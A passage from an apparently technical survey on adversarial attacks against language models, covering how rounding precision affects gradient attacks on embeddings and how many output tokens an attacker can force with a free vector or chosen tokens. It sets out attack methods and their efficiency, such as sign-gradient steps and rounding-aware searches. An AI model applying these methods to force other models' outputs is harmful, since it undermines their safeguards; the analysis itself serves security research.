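For a format with m mantissa bits, ε is 2^−(m+1), half the relative spacing just above a power of two. The figures below are calculated from this bound, not measured. They apply to a vector of length 1, and the last column compares how far rounding moves the vector with 1.41, the distance between two orthogonal token embeddings of length 1.

| Format | ε | Largest movement | Share of the distance between orthogonal tokens |
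|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00000006 | 0.000004% |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.0005 | 0.03% |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 0.0039 | 0.28% |
| 8-bit E4M3 | 2⁻⁴ | 0.0625 | 4.4% |
| 4-bit E2M1 | 2⁻² | 0.25 | 18% |

The bound assumes suitable scaling, such as the shared block scales described earlier, because a typical coordinate of a length-1 vector in 4,096 dimensions is about 1/64 in size. Even then, the smallest coordinates in a block can round to zero, but they contribute little to the vector's length. The typical movement is about 40% of the largest one, because few coordinates fall halfway between two representable values.

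A typical token embedding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies about 0.58 from the border of its nearest-token region, on the same scale. Rounding it to four bits moves it by at most about 0.25, so it remains closest to its own token. Rounding to a token can move a vector much farther. A vector midway between two orthogonal tokens lies 0.71 from each, so replacing it with either moves it about 180 times as far as bfloat16 rounding could and nearly three times as far as 4-bit rounding could.

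A small movement can still matter if the model is very sensitive to its input. Wong and colleagues show that rounding the input changes the output by at most Lε‖x‖, where L is the maximum rate at which the output changes near x. Rounding the output adds its own error. L can be large in real models, so it helps to compare these movements with perturbations that people have applied to embeddings.

Few published perturbation sizes are available. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Vijayaraj that perturbations of size 0.001 in a normalised embedding space flipped the predicted diagnosis in 12.4% of clinical cases. If those embeddings have length 1, the perturbation is twice the float16 limit but a quarter of the bfloat16 limit, so it is about the smallest change the bfloat16 grid can resolve.

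In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Islam and colleagues used a perturbation of 0.1 as their large example, which is above the limit for E4M3 and below the limit for E2M1. This comparison is rough because the model's embeddings may not have length 1. The " bark" vector in the ModernBERT-large experiment moved about 0.4 on the length-1 scale, which is more than any rounding error in the table.

Rounding distorts a perturbation close to the grid's resolution. Suppose an attacker spreads a perturbation of 0.001 evenly over 4,096 coordinates, or about 0.0000156 each. In bfloat16, a coordinate that starts on a representable value changes only if the push exceeds half the gap to the next one, which is true for coordinates smaller than about 0.0078 in magnitude. If the coordinates follow a bell curve around zero, about 38% are small enough to jump to the next value, moving up to twice as far as the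 attacker intended, and the other 62% don't change. With a perturbation of 0.1, nearly all the coordinates would change in bfloat16, but most would not in the 4-bit format.

### The staircase argument

The best argument that low precision makes the space discrete is about derivatives. Weyl AI Research's *A Fistful of Errors* (2026), which is not peer reviewed, makes this argument, stating that "No computer has ever performed a computation in R", where R is the set of real numbers. Rounding sends every number in a small interval to the same value, so a program that rounds its input gives the same output throughout that interval. The output jumps only at the midpoints between representable values. Such a function is piecewise constant. Its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so in principle a gradient-based attack has no slope to follow.

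For example, the function x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1. Suppose a computer rounds both x and x² to bfloat16, whose values just above 1 are 1/128 apart. Suppose someone then estimates the slope by increasing x slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in x.

| Increase in x | x as stored | x² as stored | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 1.0078 | 1.0156 | 3.9 |
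| 0.1 | 1.1016 | 1.2109 | 2.1 |

The smallest increase is rounded away, so the slope seems to be zero. The middle one just crosses a rounding midpoint, so the estimate is almost twice the true value. Only the largest increase gives a reasonable estimate.

A neural network rounds after every operation, so its staircase has many more edges than this one. Weyl AI Research's proposition concerns a network's weights, but the same reasoning applies to its inputs. The mathematical point is uncontroversial, whether or not the proposition has been peer-reviewed. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that coarsely rounding a network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, makes the loss piecewise constant, with zero gradient almost everywhere. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized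 Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) makes the same point about low-precision weights and inputs.

Islam and colleagues observed the staircase in real language models. They moved an input embedding in a straight line by microscopic amounts and recorded the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it scores the next token. They used 200 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and 20 with GPT-OSS-20B, all in float32. At least half of the moves changed nothing, so the median rate of change was exactly zero. A few moves caused jumps, and dividing even a small jump by a microscopic move gives a huge number, so the average rate was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. The jumps were small, and over a whole series of moves the final hidden state was never more than 0.015 from where it started.

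The results matched the pattern in the x² table. The smallest perturbations had no effect. Slightly larger ones survived the first rounding, and the layers then amplified them in a way that depended little on their direction. With a perturbation of 0.1, the response was stronger in some directions than others, broadly as the model's derivatives predicted. A gradient is useful at this larger scale, and attackers have no reason to use smaller perturbations.

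Rounding has more visible effects when two output tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had nearly equal scores, then tested a grid of inputs around that point, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. About 16% of neighbouring inputs gave different top tokens, and the areas where each token ranked first broke up into roughly 800 separate patches. An attacker's loss would still barely change across a boundary, because the two tokens have almost the same probability on either side.

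The staircase argument therefore shows only that the output is constant within extremely small cells. The kind of discreteness that matters most to an attacker would require constant output across a whole nearest-token region, which at 4-bit precision contains around 2¹⁶³⁶⁷ representable vectors. The argument also applies to every program on every digital computer, including the float32 image classifiers that gradient attacks routinely fool. Weyl AI Research accepts that ordinary continuous analysis works when rounding decisions rarely change, but makes the stronger claim that they change often enough in low-precision training to make this a different problem.

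### Why attackers still get a gradient

Attackers compute gradients with automatic differentiation rather than by making tiny changes to the input and measuring the effect. Automatic differentiation applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the network and multiplies the results together. For example, the derivative of x² is 2x. If x = 1.001 and the computer stores it as 1, automatic differentiation returns 2 × 1 = 2, close to the exact value of 2.002. The computed function is flat there, but the result isn't zero because automatic differentiation uses the derivative of squaring and leaves out the derivative of rounding.

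*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives some theoretical reassurance. It proves that when a network has bias parameters (constants that a layer adds to its result) and all its parameters are numbers that a computer can represent, automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative wherever the network has one. The remaining problems come from kinks in the activation functions. The theorem concerns the derivative of the intended mathematical function, not of the staircase that rounding produces, and it covers parameters but not inputs. The gradients that attackers compute also contain rounding errors.

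When a programmer adds an explicit rounding step, the software needs a rule for it. The usual choice is the straight-through estimator. The forward calculation rounds as normal, but the backward calculation pretends that the step was some smoother function, usually one that returns its input unchanged and so has a derivative of 1. For a loss L and a rounding function Q, the rule replaces

dL/dx = L′(Q(x)) × Q′(x), which is zero almost everywhere,

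with

dL/dx ≈ L′(Q(x)) × 1

The straight-through estimator, which replaces the zero derivative of rounding with a nonzero one, goes back to the perceptron, an early neural network from the 1950s. The resulting vector is not the true gradient of the rounded loss, and Yin and colleagues point out that it is generally not the gradient of any function. They asked why following it still reduces the loss.

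One study examined a small network with two layers of weights, whose activations could only be 0 or 1, and compared three stand-ins for the activation function when computing the gradient: the identity, which returns its input; the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; and a clipped ReLU, which also replaces numbers above 1 with 1. The study proved that with either kind of ReLU, the substitute gradient gives a downhill direction on average, and small enough steps keep lowering the loss until they reach a critical point, where the true gradient is zero. With the identity, the method can fail near certain local minima, because the substitute gradient may not shrink to zero there.

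Image classifiers with 2-bit and 4-bit activations gave similar results. On deeper networks, training with the identity or the plain ReLU could move away from a good solution and settle on one with a much higher loss. The clipped ReLU worked best.

The identity is also the stand-in that ordinary software uses when it converts a number from one format to another. For bfloat16 this is probably harmless, since the rounded value is always within 0.4% of the original. The identity resembles a function with only two possible outputs much less closely. We should therefore expect straight-through gradients to become less reliable as the number of bits falls, and attackers may need a better stand-in if a system rounds its inputs to four bits or fewer. Yin and colleagues trained weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about searching for inputs. (Attackers have used the same trick against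 image defences that block gradients, which a later section covers.)

### Updates smaller than half a step

Even with a perfect gradient, rounding can stop a search from moving. Suppose an input coordinate is 0.75 and each step should increase it by 0.001. In bfloat16, the next value above 0.75 is 0.75390625. Each step gives 0.751, which is below the midpoint of about 0.75195 and so rounds back to 0.75. After a thousand steps, the coordinate is still 0.75 instead of 1.75.

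The standard remedy is to keep a master copy of the number in a finer format, add the updates there, and round only the copy that the model uses. In float32, two steps bring the master copy to 0.752, past the midpoint, so the model's copy rounds to 0.75390625. After a thousand steps the master copy is at 1.75, the correct value.

People who train language models meet this problem constantly, because they change the weights by tiny amounts. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) puts the smallest update that changes a bfloat16 weight between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with float32 master weights, over 99.4% of the bfloat16 copies stayed the same from one step to the next.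 *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that only 0.4–0.5% of the bfloat16 weights of Qwen3-1.7B changed at each step. It estimates that a steadily drifting weight crosses a rounding boundary every 50 to 200 steps.

Training without the master copy can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) collects several cases involving models that control robots. One model scored 10 after training entirely in bfloat16 and 90 after training in float32 or mixed precision. Another model, described in a software bug report, succeeded at 0% of its tasks without float32 master weights and 94% with them.

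Rounding is less of a problem for an attacker than for a trainer. These training runs use step sizes of around one millionth, whereas an attacker changes only the input and can choose much larger steps. For a typical coordinate of 1/64, any step above about 0.00006 changes the stored bfloat16 value.

Attackers can also keep a master copy. Wong and colleagues did so when they optimised images to disrupt models that read both pictures and text. The models took their inputs in float16, but the researchers stored the perturbation in float64. The gradients were also very small, so they used only the sign of each gradient and moved every pixel value by a fixed amount:

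new perturbation = old perturbation + α × sign(gradient)

With a fixed step α, a tiny gradient still produces a full-sized move.

The model never receives the master copy, because its input has to be in the model's own numeric format. But the search can round the vector the same way each time it computes the loss, so the measured loss already includes the rounding error. The attacker then keeps the best rounded vector found so far, and rounding does not weaken the attack any further when the search ends.

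### Models with rounded weights

Most compressed language models store their weights in fewer bits. This process, called quantisation, changes the function the model computes, but it doesn't necessarily make the input grid coarser. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, for example, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) stored weights in four bits but did the calculations in float32.

One study tested whether quantisation makes code-writing models easier to mislead, using 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. It altered the instructions in three ways: capitalising random letters, swapping words for synonyms, and translating the text into German and back. It then compared each model's drop in correct programs before and after quantisation. The quantised model had the smaller drop in 51.59% of cases and the original in 42.86%, with no difference in the rest.

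Fang and colleagues conclude that quantisation often makes models more robust, but the evidence for this is weak. The percentages correspond to 65 cases against 54, with 7 ties. If quantisation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time, even if the cases were independent, which they aren't because the same models appear repeatedly and the test sets overlap. Models with 1–3 billion parameters tended to be more robust after quantisation, while those with more than 7 billion tended to be more robust in their original form.

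Fang and colleagues also found that the quantised models were more robust to random noise in the weights, especially at high noise levels. But they added noise only to parameters set up to receive gradients. Software for quantised models often switches gradients off for the quantised weights, so those models may have received less noise.

Rounding weights to very few bits can drastically change a model's answers. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave models the same token twice and recorded the most likely next token, then rounded the weights of the linear layers but not the embeddings. At 8 bits, the top prediction stayed the same for 90% of the inputs he compared. At 4 bits, it stayed the same for only 1%, or 18% when each group of 128 weights had its own scale. He used plain rounding, without the calibration that practical 4-bit methods add, and models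 often have no confident answer to such an unusual prompt. The losses in everyday use are much smaller. In Fang and colleagues' tests, 4-bit weights reduced performance on unaltered prompts by 1.19% on average.

In Vera Zúñiga's experiment, the input vectors were the same before and after the rounding, so the changes came entirely from the model. An input optimised on the full-precision version of a model may therefore work less well on a heavily compressed version. This would be a problem of transferring an attack between two models, and an attacker could avoid it by optimising on the compressed version directly. Neither study tested gradient-based attacks, so neither shows whether quantised weights make them harder.

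### Rounded activations and output scores

Rounding activations affects every intermediate vector in the network. Weyl AI Research compared the rounding noise with the signal at each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with 4-bit activations, the noise in the worst attention output had about four times the power of the signal. After the layer added this output back to the vector it had received, the noise was about 8% as large as the signal, and the model still produced coherent text. The vector that bypasses the attention step evidently carries most of the information.

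Weyl AI Research also reports a result that is harder to accept, in which an image generator had far less noise with 4-bit activations than with 8-bit ones. It attributes the difference to scaling, because the 4-bit version had a separate scale for each small block of numbers, while the 8-bit version had a single scale for a whole array. Scaling does affect how fine a grid is, but the reported 4-bit noise was only about 1% of the signal, which is difficult to reconcile with a format whose typical rounding error is about 10%.

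Switching an entire model from float32 to bfloat16 rounds the weights, embeddings and activations together. When Vera Zúñiga did this with eight models on his repeated-token inputs, the top prediction changed for 2% of inputs in the most stable model and 80% in the least stable. Most changes occurred where the top tokens were nearly tied, and they almost disappeared when he kept only inputs where the top token had a clear lead. Processing the inputs in different batches changed 163 of 3,683 predictions in bfloat16 and none of 18,254 in float32, so part of the difference between formats arises because bfloat16 arithmetic isn't reproducible.

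The output scores can lose more precision than the vectors that produce them. A model gives each possible next token a score, or logit. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) divides the space of final hidden states into regions according to which token scores highest. If the model uses the same table for input and output, with embeddings of equal length and no added constants, these are the same nearest-token regions as before, but they contain hidden states instead of inputs. The margin is the top score minus the second, and a small margin means the hidden state is close to a border. Mabrok predicts that the share of hidden states with a margin below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold, and confirms this in six small models.

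In *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, Brett (2026) repeated the test with Qwen3.5-4B-Base on 256,577 positions in a text. In bfloat16, these positions produced only 223 different margins, because the scores bfloat16 can represent are about 0.008 apart just above 1 and 0.06 apart just above 8. For instance, scores of 5.00 and 5.01 both round to 5, so a small lead becomes an exact tie.

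Brett then recomputed only the final multiplication in float32, using the same hidden states, and got 238,399 different margins. The fit to Mabrok's prediction, measured by the share of variation that a straight line explains, rose from 92.7% to 99.97%. The earlier roughness had come almost entirely from the final multiplication, and the hidden states still contained the fine detail despite being stored in bfloat16.

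The rounded scores could create flat patches in the loss an attacker optimizes, but computing the final step in float32 removes that source of them. In ordinary use, rounding matters only when the top scores are nearly tied. The median margin in Brett's data was 1.03, and only 5% of positions had margins below 0.065, which is about the spacing of bfloat16 scores just above 8. Rounding is unlikely to undo an attack that has pushed its target token well ahead of the others, but an attack that has only just succeeded may fail on different hardware.

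### Guarantees that rounding breaks

Rounding does more harm to mathematical guarantees than to gradient searches. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to an input smaller than a given radius will alter the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. The proof assumes real numbers, but rounding on a computer can make the calculated radius slightly too large, so a change just smaller than that radius can still alter the answer.

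In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for inputs inside that shell. They used gradient information to get close to the boundary, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values at random. They broke the certificate for over 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% of inputs to a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% of inputs to a neural network on the same digits. These figures count a change as small enough if its computed length is within the radius. When they required the true length to be within it, success rates were lower but still above zero.

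Standard gradient attacks do not find these inputs. The changes can be smaller than the certified radius by a difference that appears only in the 13th decimal place, and the model's gradients don't indicate where rounding goes wrong. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error grows with the size of the input and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for every result. They tested simple classifiers, but certificates for a language model's embedding space would also depend on rounded arithmetic, with many more operations.

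An attacker can also try to increase rounding errors. Wong and colleagues optimised images to enlarge the numbers inside three models that process images, since larger numbers produce larger rounding errors. The models then performed significantly worse at describing images and answering questions about them. But larger internal numbers also change a model's output in exact arithmetic, so rounding may account for only part of the damage. Wong and colleagues did not attack the text, because they expected the embedding step to limit how far such errors could spread from the text.

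### Rounding the input alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of input precision. Fang and colleagues rounded weights, as did Vera Zúñiga. The comparisons between bfloat16 and float32 changed the precision of the whole calculation, except for Brett's, which changed only the last step. Islam and colleagues moved the inputs of models that ran in float32, but did not round those inputs to coarser formats while keeping the rest of the model in float32.

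The missing experiment would be simple. A researcher could optimise a set of free vectors in float32, round only those vectors to bfloat16, E4M3 and E2M1, and measure how much the loss rises each time. Rounding to bfloat16 would probably make little difference, since it moves a vector about a hundredth as far as the " bark" vector moved. Rounding to four bits typically moves a vector about a quarter of that distance, which could well weaken an attack that rounded only at the end. A search that rounded the vectors at every step might undo most of the increase in loss, because many 4-bit vectors surround each token, but nobody seems to have tested this.

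## How much more control a free vector gives than a token

An attacker who can set a single input vector freely can dictate dozens or hundreds of output tokens. In a direct comparison on one small model, an attacker who could only swap tokens needed about eight input tokens for every output token. Both figures are minimum estimates of the attacker's control, because a better search could achieve more. Models seem to use only about one bit per coordinate of a free vector, although computers typically store 16.

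### Counting the attacker's bits

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) compares the number of inputs an attacker can choose from with the number of outputs the attacker might want. Suppose the attacker controls *a* input positions and wants the model to continue with a specific sequence of *t* tokens. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*^*t* possible sequences, so specifying one takes *t*·log₂*V* bits. An attacker who can only choose tokens has *V*^*a* possible inputs, or *a*·log₂*V* bits of choice. An attacker who can choose any *d*-dimensional vector at each position, with *p* bits per number, has *adp* bits.

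A model that always outputs its most likely token gives exactly one continuation for each input. The attacker therefore can't reach more continuations than there are inputs. To be able to force any sequence of t tokens, the attacker needs at least

t·log₂V ≤ adp with free vectors, or t ≤ a with tokens.

Pythia-70m, a small open model, has embedding dimension d = 512 and vocabulary size V = 50,304, so identifying a token takes log₂ V ≈ 15.6 bits. A free vector in a 16-bit format has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, which could in principle specify about 524 output tokens, compared with at most one for a single input token.

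Fort expects real models to fall short of this limit and measures by how much. The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per input position, so the longest target the attacker can force is

t_max = κa

The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits the attacker has to control for each output bit. One position supplies dp bits and dictates κ·log₂V bits of output. Dividing the first by the second gives χ, and rearranging gives

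κ = dp/(χ·log₂V)

For pythia-70m, χ is 21.7, so κ = 8,192/(21.7 × 15.6) ≈ 24. Fort calculated χ from the measured κ, so this result is not a successful prediction. The theory makes a testable claim only if χ is about the same in every model, in which case κ should grow in proportion to d for a given vocabulary and number format.

Fort misprints the number of possible vectors for d = 512 as 2²⁰⁴⁸, which equals 16⁵¹². With 16 bits per number, the correct count is (2¹⁶)⁵¹² = 2⁸¹⁹². The 2023 preprint, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, has the same error. The error doesn't affect the values of χ, which are calculated from dp.

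### Measuring the multiplier

In each experiment, Fort drew a random context and a random target from the vocabulary, so that the model's knowledge of language would not help. He added an adjustable vector to each of the first *a* token embeddings and ran 300 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, to make the target more likely. He did not limit how far the vectors could move, and in one illustration a single coordinate changed by more than 8.

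Each run's score was the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly. Fort repeated this for targets of one to over 1,000 tokens, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, and defined t_max as the target length at which the score falls to 50%. A multiplier of 24 therefore doesn't mean the model reproduces 24 tokens perfectly.

The limit grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With pythia-1.4b, one vector gave a t_max of 124 tokens, two gave 262, four gave 511 and eight gave 910. Fort also let the attacker change only a fraction f of the coordinates, or required the same perturbation to work for n different pairs of context and target. These restrictions reduced the limit about as much as the bit count predicts:

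t_max = κfa/n

In a model whose embedding vectors have 1,024 coordinates, changing 25 coordinates of one vector was enough to make the model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made the model recite 40 tokens of a poem.

The attacked vector can control output that does not immediately follow it. In pythia-70m, putting up to about 100 random tokens between the vector and the output made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, a single vector still controlled about eight output tokens.

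| Model | Parameters | d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ | Output bits per coordinate (16/χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 1.07 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 0.33 |
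| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | 0.64 |

Fort's abstract describes χ as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25. That range roughly fits the Pythia family, but across all eight models χ runs from 15 to 49. Wider models tend to give the attacker more control, but width alone doesn't determine how much. Three models with the same width, 2,048, have multipliers that differ by a factor of three, and pythia-2.8b is wider than pythia-1.4b but has a lower multiplier. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and width, so the difference between them probably comes from training.

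### The same attack with real tokens

Fort tested token attacks only on pythia-70m, with contexts of 40 random tokens. The search started at the first position, tried all 50,304 tokens there, kept the one that gave the lowest loss, and moved on to the next position. Forcing one chosen output token with 50% success took 11.7 replacements, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4.

These results give multipliers of 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120. Fort averages them to 0.12, or about eight input tokens per output token. The usual weighting, which gives more weight to more certain estimates, would produce a figure closer to 0.1.

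If an input bit gave the same amount of control in either kind of attack, the two multipliers would differ only because the attackers have different numbers of bits:

κ_token/κ = log₂V/(dp) = 15.6/8,192 ≈ 2 × 10⁻³

The measured ratio is 0.12/24.2, or about 5 × 10⁻³, so tokens did about 2.6 times better than predicted. The attack resistance, which is the number of input bits an attacker needs per output bit, is 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for vectors. Fort considers the prediction a close match for such a simple theory, and suggests that tokens are more efficient because the model was trained on tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors.

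The two attacks differ by a factor of about 200 in output per position, so predicting the ratio to within a factor of three is a success. But this is one ratio from one model, and both κ and κ_token depend on how good the search was. The token search never went back to an earlier position after changing a later one, so it could miss tokens that work only in combination. (A later section covers searches that use gradients to choose tokens.) A better token search would raise κ_token, and a longer or better-tuned optimisation of the vectors would raise κ, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than predicted.

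Pythia-70m is also too weak for its figure of 0.12 to be a general limit on text attacks. A capable chat model can usually repeat a passage on request, so the prompt needs only a few more tokens than the output. The multiplier is then close to 1, the theoretical maximum for arbitrary targets.

By Fort's figures, one free vector in pythia-70m gives about as much control as 200 tokens of text. Prompts can be much longer than that, so an attacker who can send only text may have as many bits to work with as one who controls a single vector. The difficulty is finding the right tokens among so many combinations. This comparison assumes that the token multiplier stays at 0.12 over hundreds of positions, but Fort tested targets of no more than four tokens.

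### The assumption of 16 bits

Fort used p = 16 because the models ran in float16, but he suggests that they very likely don't use all 16 bits and that a smaller "effective" p would be more accurate. His experiments can't determine this effective p because the formula for κ contains only the ratio p/χ. A model that uses few of the bits therefore gives the same result as one that uses all of them inefficiently.

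For pythia-70m, the ratio is 0.74 bits per coordinate. The data fit both a p of about 6, the value needed if attack resistance is 8.3 for both vectors and tokens, and a p of 0.74, the value if every usable input bit controlled one output bit.

Fort never changed the number format, which would help to separate the two explanations. With 32-bit numbers and a fixed χ, the theory predicts that κ would double. If the extra bits make no difference to the model, κ would instead stay at 24 and the calculated χ would double to 43. The attack resistance therefore depends partly on how many bits the experimenter chose to count. Output bits per coordinate, in the last column of the table, don't depend on that choice, so they are a better basis for comparing models.

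### Packing a text into one vector

Research on text compression provides a separate estimate of how much one vector can control. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single-vector soft prompt for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict every token of a given text. This is nearly the same experiment as Fort's, with a longer search.

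Their theoretical limit is also the same as Fort's with χ = 1. A Llama-3.1-8B vector has 4,096 coordinates, which at 16 bits each hold 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so one vector could hold at most about 3,860 tokens. In practice, one vector reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99% accuracy, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

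Kuratov and colleagues also measured information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. This excludes what the model could have guessed without the vector. The per-coordinate figures below are the information gain on random words divided by d.

| Model | Bits in a 16-bit vector | Longest book text, tokens | Longest random text, tokens | Information gain on random text, bits | Gain per coordinate, bits |
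|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 80 | 65 | 501 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 96 | 72 | 630 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 160 | 139 | 1,108 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 40,960 | 128 | 141 | 1,026 | 0.40 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 32,768 | 512 | 288 | 2,062 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 512 | 316 | 2,265 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,541 | 1.11 |

Llama-3.1-8B used about 7% of the bits in its vector. Counting tokens instead gives a higher share, 16% on random words, but this overstates the information. Some dictionary words split into several tokens, and the later ones are easier to guess, so an average token in these texts carries fewer than 17 bits.

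The results from Kuratov and colleagues agree fairly well with Fort's. For the four Pythia sizes that both studies tested, Fort's multipliers correspond to about 565, 1,095, 2,005 and 1,638 bits. These figures count every target token at t_max, although the model got only about half of them right. Halving the figures gives 283, 547, 1,003 and 819 bits, and each result from Kuratov and colleagues lies between Fort's full and halved figures for that size. In both studies the 2.8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 1.4-billion one.

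Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors, as in Fort's law. Sixteen vectors in Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as a single vector did. Mamba models, which don't use attention, behave similarly, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

The limit depended on how surprising the text was to the model, not just on its length. A vector could reproduce a text perfectly if the model's total uncertainty about the text, in bits, was below a threshold specific to that model. Fort's random targets are therefore close to a worst case for the attacker. An attacker who wants ordinary sentences needs fewer bits per token, and one who would accept any of many phrasings needs even fewer.

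*Memory Tokens* (2025) uses a similar method but adds the trained vector to the embedding table as a new token, and that one token can then retrieve a whole text. An ordinary token provides only 16 or 17 bits of choice because the attacker has to pick from a fixed table. An attacker who could add a row to the table could therefore supply a free vector through text alone.

### Exact output and small errors

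Fort and Kuratov et al. both gave the model the correct earlier tokens when scoring each token. A model that generates freely continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) repeated the compression experiment and stopped optimising at about 99% accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B then generated freely from the vector, only 0.4% of the tokens matched, because the remaining errors were mostly in the first two tokens.

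They fixed this by building up the target one token at a time, continuing only when every token so far was correct. With this method, one vector in Llama-3.1-8B held 1,438 tokens on average. The main results report perfect free generation, but an appendix reports 68–70% for the basic version of the method with ordinary decoding. The search stopped as soon as the right token was barely ahead, and the software added numbers in a different order during generation, which reversed some near-ties. Running the model in float32 didn't fix the problem.

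Requiring every correct token to have a clear lead over the alternatives made generation perfect in one version, but it reduced the vector's capacity to 700 tokens. Exact control of long outputs is therefore considerably more limited than the headline figures suggest. An attacker who needs only a short or roughly correct output can avoid most of this limitation.

The effect does not depend on giving the model correct earlier tokens. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) got unmodified models to produce accurate sequences of many tokens in a single pass, without feeding any of the output back. According to Tarasov and colleagues, two trained vectors were enough to produce hundreds of tokens.

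### Why most of the bits go unused

Part of the gap between stored and usable bits is due to the search. Tarasov and colleagues changed only the step size in their optimiser and raised the capacity of Pythia-1.4B from 188 tokens to 558, or from 581 bits to 1,737. Kuratov and colleagues had measured 793 bits for the same model on the same books. Restricting the search to 256 adjustable directions in the embedding space raised the capacity of another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, from 1,208 bits to 3,271. That is about 1.6 bits per coordinate, the highest figure in any of these studies but only a tenth of the 16 bits stored. Fort used 300 steps at a single step size, so the results probably underestimate what a free vector can do.

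The number of tokens a model can reproduce from a vector also depends on how well the model can decode it. Tarasov and colleagues removed the later layers of several models, briefly trained each shortened model further, and repeated the compression. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with only its first layer, 180 with its first two, 304 with its first four and 625 with its first eight, compared with 774 for the full model of 36 layers. The vector had the same number of coordinates in every version, so the number of bits it could store can't explain the differences.

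Many different vectors produce the same output. When Kuratov and colleagues compressed the same 64-token text from different random starting points, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was almost never above 0.8, and the model made errors when given a vector partway between two solutions. For each text, Tarasov and colleagues started every search from the same point and varied the step size. The solutions were 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as from the starting point.

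This redundancy reduces the number of bits that can control the output. If the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible vectors in Llama-3.1-8B can select among only about 2⁴⁵⁴¹ outputs, each output corresponds on average to about 2⁶¹⁰⁰⁰ vectors. The attacker needs to find only one of these vectors, which helps explain why a few hundred gradient steps are often enough.

### What one bit per coordinate means for precision

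The capacity of one bit per coordinate is an average over the whole vector, so it does not mean that an attacker could round each coordinate to one bit. Small changes in many coordinates at once could still affect the output. None of these studies rounded the finished vectors to fewer bits to see whether they still worked.

Tarasov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured the area that gave more than 90% accuracy in a two-dimensional slice of the embedding space around their search path. This area shrank by a factor of roughly 100 as the text grew to the longest that the vector could hold. They also approximated the vectors for Llama-3.1-8B with a limited number of directions. About 83 directions captured 99% of the variation along the search path, but near-perfect reproduction needed substantially more.

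The precision an attacker needs therefore probably depends on how long and exact the target is. A vector that only has to force one word tolerates a lot of error and might still work after rounding to four bits, but the same rounding could ruin a vector near its capacity, which tolerates much less.

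## Using gradients to choose replacement tokens

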